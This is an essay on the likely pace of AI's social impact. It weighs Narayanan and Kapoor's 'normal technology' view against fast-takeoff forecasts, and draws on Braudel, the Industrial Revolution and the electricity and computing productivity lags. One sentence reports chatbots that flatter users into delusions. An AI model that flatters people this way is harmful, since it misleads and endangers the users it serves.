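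Tests on people are harder to speed up. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Better AI could choose more promising drugs, so that fewer trials fail, but it can't shorten a five-year follow-up. Getting permission is another obstacle. Air traffic control has stayed out of date because many parties have to agree to a new system and pay for it, and a better design does little to bring that about. Event forecasters would answer that AI can also draft the rules, lobby for them and persuade the people who object. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully surpass trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The two camps have made opposite predictions on this point, which researchers could test.

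Companies with an urgent reason to change may also move much faster than a public service with no competitors. Armed forces may have the most urgent reason of all, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay because its capabilities are secret and its dynamics unusual. Alexander and his co-authors expect armed forces to be among the boldest users of AI, and the essay does not address that part of their case.

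### Why there is no scenario for 2035

Forecasters from the AI 2027 group have asked Narayanan and Kapoor what they think the world will look like in 2027, and the two reply that it will look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to say, and they defend the refusal in their guide.

One reason is that social effects are much harder to predict than the technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say Kokotajlo has conceded that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions that some people develop while talking to flattering chatbots. Many had also expected AI manipulation of elections, which did not happen. If a very good technical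 forecaster couldn't foresee the social effects five years ahead, a detailed account of society in 2045 is unlikely to be useful.

They also think people will choose between very different futures, so writing a scenario means assuming the outcome of political decisions that haven't been made. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but would have wasted their effort trying to predict electricity or computers.

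These are fair objections to narratives, but they don't rule out dated numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has projected employment for 2035 without describing anyone's life in that year. A claim that change will take decades already implies that most of it will still be to come in 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid false precision by leaving this implication vague, but they also make it hard to check in 2035 whether they were right.

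### Positions in between

Many readers have tried to find a position between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the result may be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each account has its own explanation of how technology changes society. For the same reason, they say that if their own account is wrong, it will probably be wrong as a whole.

The warning is sound when people average the dates. Someone who averages 2027 and, say, 2055 gets 2041, a year that neither explanation supports. But the warning doesn't apply to Tom Davidson's forecast, which combines a fast takeoff with slower adoption without contradiction.

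Narayanan and Kapoor allow for mixed positions. They say their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one and reject the other. In 2026 Narayanan also distinguished recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none implies any of the others. On that view, a forecaster could expect self-improvement next year and a transformed economy in the 2040s, which many people would call a middle position.

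### What would count against the view

According to the guide, news about capabilities should hardly affect the argument. Some readers found the argument more convincing in 2025 because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might have misunderstood it. A breakthrough the next day shouldn't have made anyone more sceptical either. This is consistent, but it leaves only AI's effects as evidence, which they expect to take decades to appear. They even describe the core of the thesis as "almost tautological" to people who share it.

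Some of the essay's claims could fail sooner. Besides the prediction about persuasion, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also say they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and that the adoption rate of new applications will remain a key measure, though they set no threshold for it. If most hospitals let an AI prescribe drugs without a doctor's review within three years of its going on sale, that would be very hard to reconcile with four slow stages. Narayanan and Kapoor could still reply that society had chosen badly, since they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", but they would then be defending their advice while conceding that their forecast was wrong.

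Narayanan and Kapoor make their clearest concession in a footnote to the guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The footnote fits awkwardly with their argument in the main text that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside its technical design. If those obstacles were certain to hold, it wouldn't matter how AI companies did their research, so the footnote makes sense only if Narayanan and Kapoor see some chance that a much more capable AI would get past the obstacles. By July 2026 Narayanan had moved the condition into his main argument, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that self-improvement might cause.

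He also pointed out that people use the term loosely. A company might announce self-improvement because its AI had tried thousands of small changes to a model's design and kept the ones that worked, a process researchers have automated for years. Or it might do so because its AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. Only something close to the second would seriously threaten the thesis.

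In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes agents that dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with over half of their budget for AI services unspent.

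Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor raise both problems, and add that their own well-known position could have influenced the work. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, and say that people should expect dramatic gains in AI progress if the remaining obstacles to automated research turn out to be easy to remove. The condition in the footnote may be closer to being met. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, largely thanks to AI's help, although Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

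### The view in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to take decades to spread, though they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They now give self-improvement much more attention than the 2025 essay did, which covered it in a few sentences. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and put measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. They are also expanding the essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

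The new organisation treats slow institutions as a problem to work on. Kapoor and colleagues complain that discussion usually ends once someone points out that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs. They want to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing, and how regulators might work differently. Their forecast of decades therefore depends partly on whether reformers succeed. If regulators found a safe way to halve the length of drug trials, AI would affect medicine sooner than the pace of past technologies would imply, even if the four-stage account were correct.

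## The historians' case for long durations, and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's impact to take decades, which is a short time by the standards of Fernand Braudel (1902–1985), the French historian who did most to make timescale a subject of argument among historians. Braudel thought the most important changes take centuries and are too slow for the people living through them to notice. He did not write about AI, so applying his ideas to it means arguing by analogy. The analogy is still useful because Braudel gave reasons for distrusting the kind of evidence that event forecasters often rely on, and other historians have had decades to find the weak points in them.

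### Three speeds of history

Braudel made his name in 1949 with *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II*, a history of the sea and its peoples in the 16th century. Its three parts describe the same period, but each deals with change at a different speed. The first covers mountains, coasts, climate and habits that hardly changed, such as moving flocks between summer and winter pastures or keeping ships in port through the winter. The second covers economies, states and societies, which changed over decades as population grew and prices rose. Only the third turns to battles, treaties and rulers. According to the London Review of Books, Braudel's wife remembered him saying "We are in the 16th century" as they watched a boat full of firewood come slowly into port in Dubrovnik in the 1930s.

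Braudel (1958), in *Histoire et sciences sociales*, defined the three speeds in general terms. An event is brief and explosive. A conjuncture is a movement lasting roughly ten to fifty years, and his example is European prices, which rose from 1791 to 1817 and then fell until 1852. A structure is an arrangement that erodes very slowly. It supports the people who live within it but also sets limits they can hardly get beyond. The longue durée is the time a structure lasts, often several centuries.

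Some structures are physical, such as a mountain range or a climate, but Braudel thought habits of mind could be just as confining. European scholars accepted Aristotle's picture of the universe almost without challenge until Galileo, Descartes and Newton. Painters depicted space with the same geometry from the early Renaissance in Florence until cubism.

His main economic example is the merchant capitalism of western Europe, which he thought stayed more or less in place from the 14th century to about 1750. Throughout, populations were fragile and sometimes shrank for a century. Water was by far the best way to move goods, so growth was concentrated along the coasts. Merchants dominated the economy, and bad harvests repeatedly damaged it. These features survived four centuries of wars and political upheavals that changed much else.

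### The charge against events

Braudel's complaint about event history is partly about causes and partly about evidence. On causes, the preface to *The Mediterranean* describes events as "crests of foam that the tides of history carry on their strong backs", which implies that events don't drive the slower changes beneath them. In the 1958 essay he wrote that all of history can be rethought in relation to its slowest layers, and that everything gravitates around them. In a remark quoted in Macfarlane's *Fernand Braudel and Global History*, he even doubted that small causes could ever produce something lasting centuries.

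Braudel accepted that an event sometimes reveals a very deep movement, and said the only real mistake would be to choose one kind of history and exclude the others. For example, he gave some weight to the battle of Lepanto, in which a Christian fleet destroyed most of the Ottoman navy in October 1571. He headed his discussion of the result with a question, "A victory that led nowhere?" The Ottomans quickly rebuilt their fleet, Venice deserted the alliance in 1573, and by September 1574 the Ottomans had retaken Tunis. But Braudel concluded that the victory had at least broken the spell of Turkish supremacy.

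Braudel argued that people are poor judges of what matters in their own time, which limits what their documents can show. Late 19th-century historians reconstructed politics step by step from ambassadors' letters and parliamentary debates, and Braudel thought they had confused authentic documents with the whole truth. An ambassador's letter can be genuine even if its writer has no idea that prices have been rising for a century. Braudel also warned that people who study only the present will notice whatever moves fast, glitters, has just changed or makes a noise.

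The warning about evidence fits AI well. Model releases, test scores and company announcements arrive every week with a date attached. Nobody announces it when insurers gradually stop covering a certain kind of mistake, or when schools stop setting essays as homework. A forecaster who works from the news will therefore see many events and few structures. This is a reason to look for less publicized evidence, but it doesn't prove that the publicized events are unimportant. Braudel himself made an exception for a new technology. He mocked people who traced everything to the Yalta conference or the battle of Dien Bien Phu, but conceded that the launch of the Sputnik satellites, a few months before he wrote, was an event of a different order.

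Braudel's claim about causes is much weaker. To show that structures govern events, he had to explain how the layers affect one another, and even admirers thought he had failed. Macfarlane compares his books to a museum with three floors and hardly any stairs between them, and cites the historian Felix Gilbert, who found the gap between structure and event "almost unbridgeable". Many things also belong to more than one layer. A hurricane is both an event and part of the climate, and monarchy is political but lasts for centuries. The political scientist Paul Pierson has since pointed out that slow causes can have fast outcomes, which people tend to miss when they divide history into three separate layers.

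Macfarlane traces some of Braudel's dislike of events to the Second World War. Braudel drafted *The Mediterranean* as a prisoner in Germany, where he received a constant supply of war news from enemy radio and newspapers, and from London over secret receivers. He later wrote that he had needed to believe that destiny was written at a deeper level. This may explain why he held his view so strongly, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

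### An event that changed a structure

By the end of the 1970s, few historians still shared Braudel's hostility to events. The American historian William Sewell gave the most developed reply in *Logics of History* (2005). He keeps the distinction between structure and event but treats events as the means by which structures change. Most happenings leave structures as they were, and he reserves the word "event" for the rare ones that change them.

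In Sewell's account, a structure consists of ideas and resources that reinforce each other. The French monarchy, for instance, rested on the idea that the king was sovereign and on soldiers who obeyed him. The soldiers obeyed because they accepted the idea, and the idea was easier to accept because he had soldiers. As Beck, Bolender and colleagues summarise it in *Eventful Archaeology*, a structure breaks when a run of chance events separates its resources from its ideas, and people can then combine the two in a new way.

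Sewell's example is the taking of the Bastille. On 14 July 1789 a Parisian crowd looking for gunpowder, and afraid that royal troops were about to attack the city, captured the fortress and killed its governor. At Versailles, many deputies of the new National Assembly were horrified by the bloodshed. Then the king withdrew his troops, and the deputies realised that the crowd had saved them. Over the next week or so, they came to describe the attack as a legitimate act by a sovereign people. The word "revolution", which had been used for almost any sudden change in the affairs of a state, came to mean a rising in which the people remade the state by right. *Storming the Bastille, and what makes an event revolutionary* (2015) quotes Sewell's conclusion that these days created an "enduring articulation of popular violence to popular sovereignty".

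If he is right, Braudel was wrong to doubt that small causes can have effects lasting centuries. Slow causes did help bring on the crisis of 1789. Braudel cites Ernest Labrousse, who thought an economic depression that began in 1774 was one of the Revolution's main sources. But a depression explains why people were angry and hungry, not why politicians decided that an armed crowd could speak for the nation, an idea that revolutionaries in many countries used for the next two hundred years.

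Sewell's argument has its own weakness, because nobody can rerun July 1789 without the storming of the Bastille to see whether some other riot would have had the same effect a month later. His definition is also hard to use in advance, because a happening counts as an event only if it changes a structure, and that takes time to establish. A forecaster who calls the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 an event in this sense is predicting that it will change a structure, which a historian in 2100 may be able to check.

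Sewell took much of his theory from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, whose best-known case involves the sudden arrival of new technology. When Captain Cook landed in Hawaii in January 1779, during a festival for the god Lono, Sahlins thinks the Hawaiians received him as Lono. They killed him a few weeks later, when he came back at the wrong point in the ritual calendar. Kamehameha, who became king soon afterwards, adopted Cook as an ancestral spirit and protected European traders. The guns and ships he got from them helped him conquer all the islands, which nobody had done before. The anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere disputes part of this, arguing that the Hawaiians made Cook a chief, not a god. Sewell sides with Sahlins but thinks his own point holds either way. European weapons transformed Hawaii very quickly, and Hawaiian ideas about gods and kings determined who got the weapons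 and what he did with them.

### Whether a longer view is a better one

Jo Guldi and David Armitage tried to revive Braudel's programme in *The History Manifesto* (2014). They argued that since the 1970s historians had retreated into studies of a few years or decades, leaving economists to advise governments, and that public life had become more short-sighted as a result. With digitised archives, one person could now search centuries of documents, and Guldi and Armitage wanted historians to use these archives to study problems such as climate change and inequality.

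Deborah Cohen and Peter Mandler replied in the *American Historical Review* in 2015. They said the evidence on dissertations and books showed that historians had been covering longer periods during the years of the supposed retreat. They also denied that covering more years makes a study more important or more useful to governments.

Their second objection, the one that matters for forecasting, is that how much history a forecaster needs depends on the decision the forecast is for. Five centuries of data on clerical work would do little to help a school-leaver deciding whether to train as a bookkeeper, because she needs to know about the next ten years. A government setting up a pension system to last for generations has more use for long histories, since it needs to know which arrangements have survived earlier upheavals. It also has to decide what to measure, which can matter as much as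 the number of years covered.

### The Industrial Revolution, fast or slow

The Industrial Revolution is a good test of the case for long durations, because it ended the economic structure that Braudel described. Earlier scholars saw it as a sharp break. In 1960 the economist W. W. Rostow called it Britain's "take-off" and dated it to 1783–1802. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's 1962 national income figures gave him some support, showing growth accelerating strongly from about 1780.

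In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley reworked these figures and found much slower growth. The table gives approximate growth rates in per cent a year, all from Crafts except Deane and Cole's.

| What is measured | 1760–1780 | 1780–1801 | 1801–1831 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income per head (Deane and Cole) | 0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Income per head (Crafts) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
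| Total output | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Output of cotton goods | 5 | 10 | 6 |

Income per head doubles in about 43 years at 1.6% annual growth and in nearly 140 years at 0.5%. Between 1801 and 1831, average income rose by roughly 60% on the older figures but by only about 17% on the newer ones. A worker who lived through those years might well not have noticed the smaller rise amid wars and bad harvests.

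Much of the difference comes from the weight given to cotton. By Crafts's estimates, cotton made up about 3% of British industry in 1770 and about 17% in 1801. If cotton grows by 10% a year and everything else by 1%, industry as a whole grows by about 1.3% a year when cotton's share is 3%, and by about 2.5% when it is 17%. An index that gives cotton its later share from the start therefore greatly overstates early industrial growth. Later work, including a large 2015 reconstruction of British output by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, has broadly supported the lower estimates of growth.

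The slower picture still includes a break from earlier growth. Cotton output more than tripled in the 1780s. Total output clearly accelerated on Crafts's own figures, though income per head hardly did because the population was growing fast. Crafts also stressed that workers had left farming unusually early, so that by 1840 fewer than a third of British men worked on the land. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national averages hide what was most revolutionary, such as the transformation of particular regions and the factory work of women and children.

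So the same thirty or forty years can be an abrupt event in the cotton trade and a gradual trend in national income. The third choice, the period covered, also matters, because a gradual trend can look like an event over a longer period. On a chart of the last thousand years, even the slow growth Crafts describes would look like the start of a steep rise. The economist DeLong divides the era since 1750 into a first stage, until 1870, that opened up new possibilities and a second, from 1870 to 2010, that set the pattern for the future.

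The arithmetic of cotton also applies to AI, because a sector that starts at 3% of the economy can grow extremely fast for years before it has much effect on national statistics. If AI transforms software or AI research first, the change there could be abrupt while national income still grows slowly, and it would not be evidence that the whole economy is about to follow. Cotton became the most important part of industrialisation only because it kept growing and other industries mechanised after it, which took most of a century.

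### A slow Singularity

Some writers have used the Industrial Revolution to question whether AI is a new event at all. Vinge's "Singularity" was a moment in the near future when superhuman intelligence would end the human era. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) replied in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and was over by the close of 1918. In those years, technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, railways and telegraphs removed old limits of distance, and people's way of life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems that processed information and treated people as disposable. Shalizi introduces the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", but it makes the serious point that the people who lived through this period had no single day on which the world changed.

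In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) gives no end date, arguing that we are still somewhere in the middle of one very long transformation whose successive stages are mechanisation, electrification, computing and AI. He thinks each stage spreads slowly because people have to fight over who will gain and who will lose from it. He compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense more knowledge than anyone could hold into a usable form. For example, a price condenses knowledge about the supply of wheat, as a language model does for a large part of what people have written.

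Farrell insists that his position isn't a compromise between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. He complains that the first makes social upheaval look like "irrelevant froth" compared with the question of human survival, and that the second says little about what the upheaval will be. Treating social upheaval as froth oddly reverses Braudel, who would have seen the great event as froth and studied the slow reordering of society.

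The idea of a slow Singularity is useful for deciding what to look for, but it is a poor forecast. Shalizi ends the transformation in 1918, DeLong ends its second stage in 2010, and Farrell thinks the transformation is still going on. Braudel wrote in 1958 that we had not yet come out of the Industrial Revolution. No measurement could settle which of them is right, because they are choosing where to divide a continuous history. Placing AI in a long series also gives no basis for predicting how fast the next stage will be, because stages of one process can differ greatly in speed. Shalizi's list even includes growth so unpredictable that geniuses failed to extrapolate it. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development by 2028 could accept everything Farrell says about the past two centuries without changing that forecast.

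### Centuries of change in one lifetime

An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, considers whether AI could change a structure of the longue durée within a single human life, and compares two invented Americans. Thomas Avery is born in rural Georgia in 1865, into a life that a 15th-century peasant would largely have recognised, and dies in 1945 in a city with electric light, cars and aeroplanes. Mary Gonzalez, who lives from 1945 to 2025, sees the civil-rights movement and the rise of the internet, but big companies, mass media, wage labour and the main political institutions remain in place throughout her life. The essay suggests that people alive today might live through as much change as Avery did.

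Its other historical case is the Black Death, which killed between 30% and 50% of England's population in the 14th century. Landowners suddenly had too few workers, and in 1351 Parliament passed a law to freeze wages and stop people changing jobs. The law failed, wages rose, and serfdom declined. But serfdom took well over a century to disappear from most of England, so this is a better example of a sudden cause with a slow effect than of a structure changing within one lifetime. Avery's lifetime is the stronger case, although much of the change he saw happened slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

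The essay also says Braudel accepted that structures could occasionally change fast, such as in wars or revolutions, but it cites no passage. His own examples are more reliable evidence. Merchant capitalism lasted four centuries, until the upheaval of the 18th century, and a few generations of astronomers and mathematicians overturned Aristotle's model of the universe. Braudel clearly thought that structures could end, and that inventions and ideas could help end them.

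The analogy with Braudel's long-lasting structures gives only limited support to people who expect AI to change little. If a structure has lasted four hundred years, that is a good reason to expect it to last another decade, but a weaker one if something has started to remove whatever held it in place. Braudel's structures included limits on productivity as well as mountains and climates. A shortage of skilled human thought has limited every economy so far, and AI might relieve that shortage. To judge whether it will, we need evidence about AI that we can't get from the history of the Mediterranean.

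The R Street essay finds AI in schools, newsrooms and offices, but concludes that it has not yet reversed a basic social assumption and has changed little about the functions of the state or most people's daily routines. It suggests watching for when people stop assuming that work depends on human judgement. That could take forty years and still fall well within one lifetime. Such a timescale would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the pace of change, but would still be fast by Braudel's standards.

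## Do the delays of electricity and computing apply to AI?

People who expect AI to take decades to change the economy often cite electricity as a precedent. Thomas Edison started selling electric power in 1882, but American factories gained little from it until the 1920s. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, made this delay famous and suggested that computers were going through something similar. Whether the pattern applies to AI depends on what caused the delay, and AI shares only some of the causes.

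### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A single steam engine or water wheel usually powered an entire late 19th-century factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how it turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

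The first electric motors barely changed how factories worked. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

During the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn a total of about a mile of shafting. Owners could now shut down one department while the others kept working, and they could put machines that did related jobs in the same room. The last stage, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

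Unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor, looked wasteful at first. The machines in a group rarely all ran at full power at once, so a shared motor could be fairly small. Separate motors often needed five to seven times as much capacity in total. They did save energy, but energy was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even halving a factory's energy bill would have cut those costs by 1.5% at most.

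The main gain came from rearranging the factory. Machines could stand in the order the work passed through them, overhead cranes could move freely where the shafts had been, and a fault stopped only one machine. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

Engineers therefore knew about the main benefit two decades before most factories got it. Devine gives several reasons for the delay. Toolmakers still designed most machines to run from belts. Electricity companies were small, and in 1909 factories had to generate the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Owners were also unwilling to scrap equipment that still worked (one shoe factory in Maine kept its old shafts until 1962), so unit drive spread most easily in new factories.

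*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David giving a similar explanation. David said the delay was largely because replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" was unprofitable. He added that architects and engineers had to work out the details in many kinds of factory before enough of them had the necessary experience.

### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows how electricity spread through American factories and how their productivity changed. The shares and productivity figures are Devine's, with productivity rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

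| Year | Electricity's share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electricity provided more than half the power, but output per hour had risen by only 28% in 20 years. It then rose by 72% in ten. Counting electric motors would have suggested that the change was half complete when most of the gains were still to come. The spread of unit drive would have been a better measure, but nobody collected figures on it. Devine infers from technical journals, textbooks and machine designs that unit drive became common only after the First World War.

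Economists often measure efficiency by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, find that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industrial groups, which suggests a common cause.

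Electricity wasn't the only common cause. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the war, and new laws restricted it permanently in the 1920s. Hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more out of each worker. An investment boom helped them pay for new factories. Electricity had also become much cheaper, partly because political changes had allowed large regional companies to escape regulation by individual towns. The delay of about forty years therefore depended on economic and political conditions as well as on the technology. Earlier reform of the power companies might have shortened it, and a weak economy in the 1920s might have made it longer.

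There is also a mathematical reason to expect the biggest gains late. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after more than half of production has switched to it. To see why, suppose that switching cuts a producer's costs by a fraction g, and that a share s of production has switched. Average cost is then 1 − g·s times its original level, and productivity grows at the rate

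g · (ds/dt) / (1 − g·s)

If the share of production that has switched to the technology, s, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the technology's contribution to annual productivity growth peaks at s = (1 − √(1 − g)) / g, where g is the fraction by which switching cuts costs. For a cost saving of 30%, the peak comes when 54% of production has switched. If use also takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 90%, the technology adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth when 5% of production has switched, and about 2 points a year at the peak.

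The formula assumes that everyone gains the same amount by switching. In practice, factories that only replaced the steam engine gained far less than those that rebuilt around unit drive, which delayed the benefits further. But the formula doesn't imply that the rise from 10% to 90% must take 20 years. If AI went through the same curve in four years, its largest effect would still come after the halfway point, but it would be five times as large per year.

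### Computers and the Solow paradox

By the late 1980s American companies had bought many computers, but economists could find little sign of the benefits. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). The puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that US output per hour of work grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997.

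One explanation is that computers, like cotton in 1770, were still too small a part of the economy to make much difference. David reports the economist Daniel Sichel's estimates for 1987 to 1993. The stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year, but its earnings were only about 0.9% of the economy's output. Software grew by about 15% a year, and its earnings were about 0.7% of output. Multiplying each growth rate by its share gives 0.15 and 0.11 percentage points, so hardware and software together added about a quarter of a point to annual growth.

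David accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves the collapse in TFP growth unexplained. He thinks companies used personal computers much as mill owners had used their first motors. Companies added the computers to their mainframes, often as little more than a screen and keyboard, and started with whatever disrupted the organisation least. Staff could produce more reports, and better-looking ones, but companies didn't rethink who needed the reports or what work they were for.

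After 1995, US output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, roughly twice its earlier pace, and David's article came to look prescient. The improvement came about 25 years after the microprocessor, sooner than the equivalent gains from electricity. But in the mid-2000s growth fell back by about half. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) found a slowdown after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

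By David and Wright's account, the surge from electricity in the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, while the surge from computing lasted about ten years. If AI resembles computing more closely than electricity, its benefits could arrive sooner and also fade sooner.

David tried to show that electricity and computers had spread at similar speeds, but his evidence is less convincing than his account of the factories. On the simplest comparison, computers spread faster. Their share of the services that businesses got from their equipment rose from about 0.5% to 38% in 18 years, while electricity's share of factory power took 25 years to rise by the same amount. David argued that the growth of motors on the factory floor was a fairer measure for electricity. By that measure, electricity grew 26.2% a year, almost the same as the 26.4% for computers. But the computer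 figure relies on extrapolating from 1992 to 1997, and the two measures cover quite different things. David warned that such resemblances were probably coincidences, and that nobody could infer the future path of computing from the history of the dynamo.

### How investment can look like decline

Reorganising a company costs money, but official statistics largely miss the resulting improvements. If employees spend a year working out better procedures, statisticians count their hours but usually don't record the procedures as an investment, as they would a new machine. As a result, measured productivity growth is too low in a technology's early years and too high later, when the procedures start to raise output. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named this effect after the shape of its graph, which dips before it climbs.

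Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce goods worth 100 a year. In years 1 and 2, it takes 10 of them off production to redesign its procedures around a new technology. Meanwhile, the technology makes the other 90 slightly more productive. The redesign is worth 10 a year, which is what those 10 workers would otherwise have produced. In year 3, they go back to production and everyone uses the new procedures.

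| Year | Workers making goods | Goods produced | Measured growth | Goods plus redesign work | True growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 90 | 92 | −8% | 102 | +2% |
| 2 | 90 | 95 | +3% | 105 | +3% |
| 3 | 100 | 112 | +18% | 112 | +7% |

The company employs 100 people throughout, so the growth rates also apply to output per worker. Measured productivity falls in year 1, although the company is already better off. It jumps in year 3, mainly because 10 people have returned to work that statisticians count. Productivity rises by 12% over the three years on either measure, so the J-curve affects the timing of the gain but not its size.

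The effect was substantial for computing but explains only part of its disappointing record. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated that including the missing investment put US TFP 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by only about 0.3% a year over those 13 years, while annual growth in output per hour had fallen by more than a percentage point, so most of the slowdown was probably real. They also looked for a similar effect from AI and found one that was small but growing, well before companies could reorganise around chatbots.

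The J-curve makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret. During the dip, aggregate statistics can look the same whether companies are making valuable changes that statisticians can't see or wasting money on a technology that doesn't help. To tell the difference, a forecaster would need to look inside companies for signs that they had changed how they work, and then check whether those that changed first had begun to outperform the others.

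### Two centuries of adoption lags

Electricity and computing are only two cases. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) provides the broadest evidence on delays. It covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn had no list of dates on which each country first used each technology. They inferred the dates from the shape of later growth. When a country has just adopted a technology, use grows very fast from almost nothing, and then the growth slows. Leaving out the terms for national income, their equation is

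m(t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T)

where m is the logarithm of the amount in use, such as the tonnage of steamships, and T is the year of adoption. The last term adds c/(t − T) to the growth rate, so its contribution is ten times as large 5 years after adoption as it is 50 years after. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data, applied them to every other country, and then found the T that fitted each country best.

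In the working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But for nearly a third of the combinations of country and technology, the method gave dates more than ten years before the technology was invented, and the main results use only the two-thirds that looked plausible and precise. The median lag in that version was 35 years, but some very long lags raised the average to 47.

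A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries about 4.3 years faster, and this trend began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that it can't continue in a straight line. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) dates personal computers to 1973 and puts their average lag at 14 years. Subtracting 4.3 years for each later decade would give a technology invented in 2022 a lag of about minus 7 years.

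Fink and his co-authors at the World Intellectual Property Organization extended the analysis to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years, the internet 6, and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks only 2. The shortest lags may be underestimates. The data on 4G count the people within range of a network, whether or not they use it, so they measure deployment more than adoption. The data also end in 2023, only 14 years after 4G was introduced, so they can't yet include any longer lags. Some recent technologies have spread slowly. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars 37, probably in part because they needed expensive equipment and, for a long time, subsidies.

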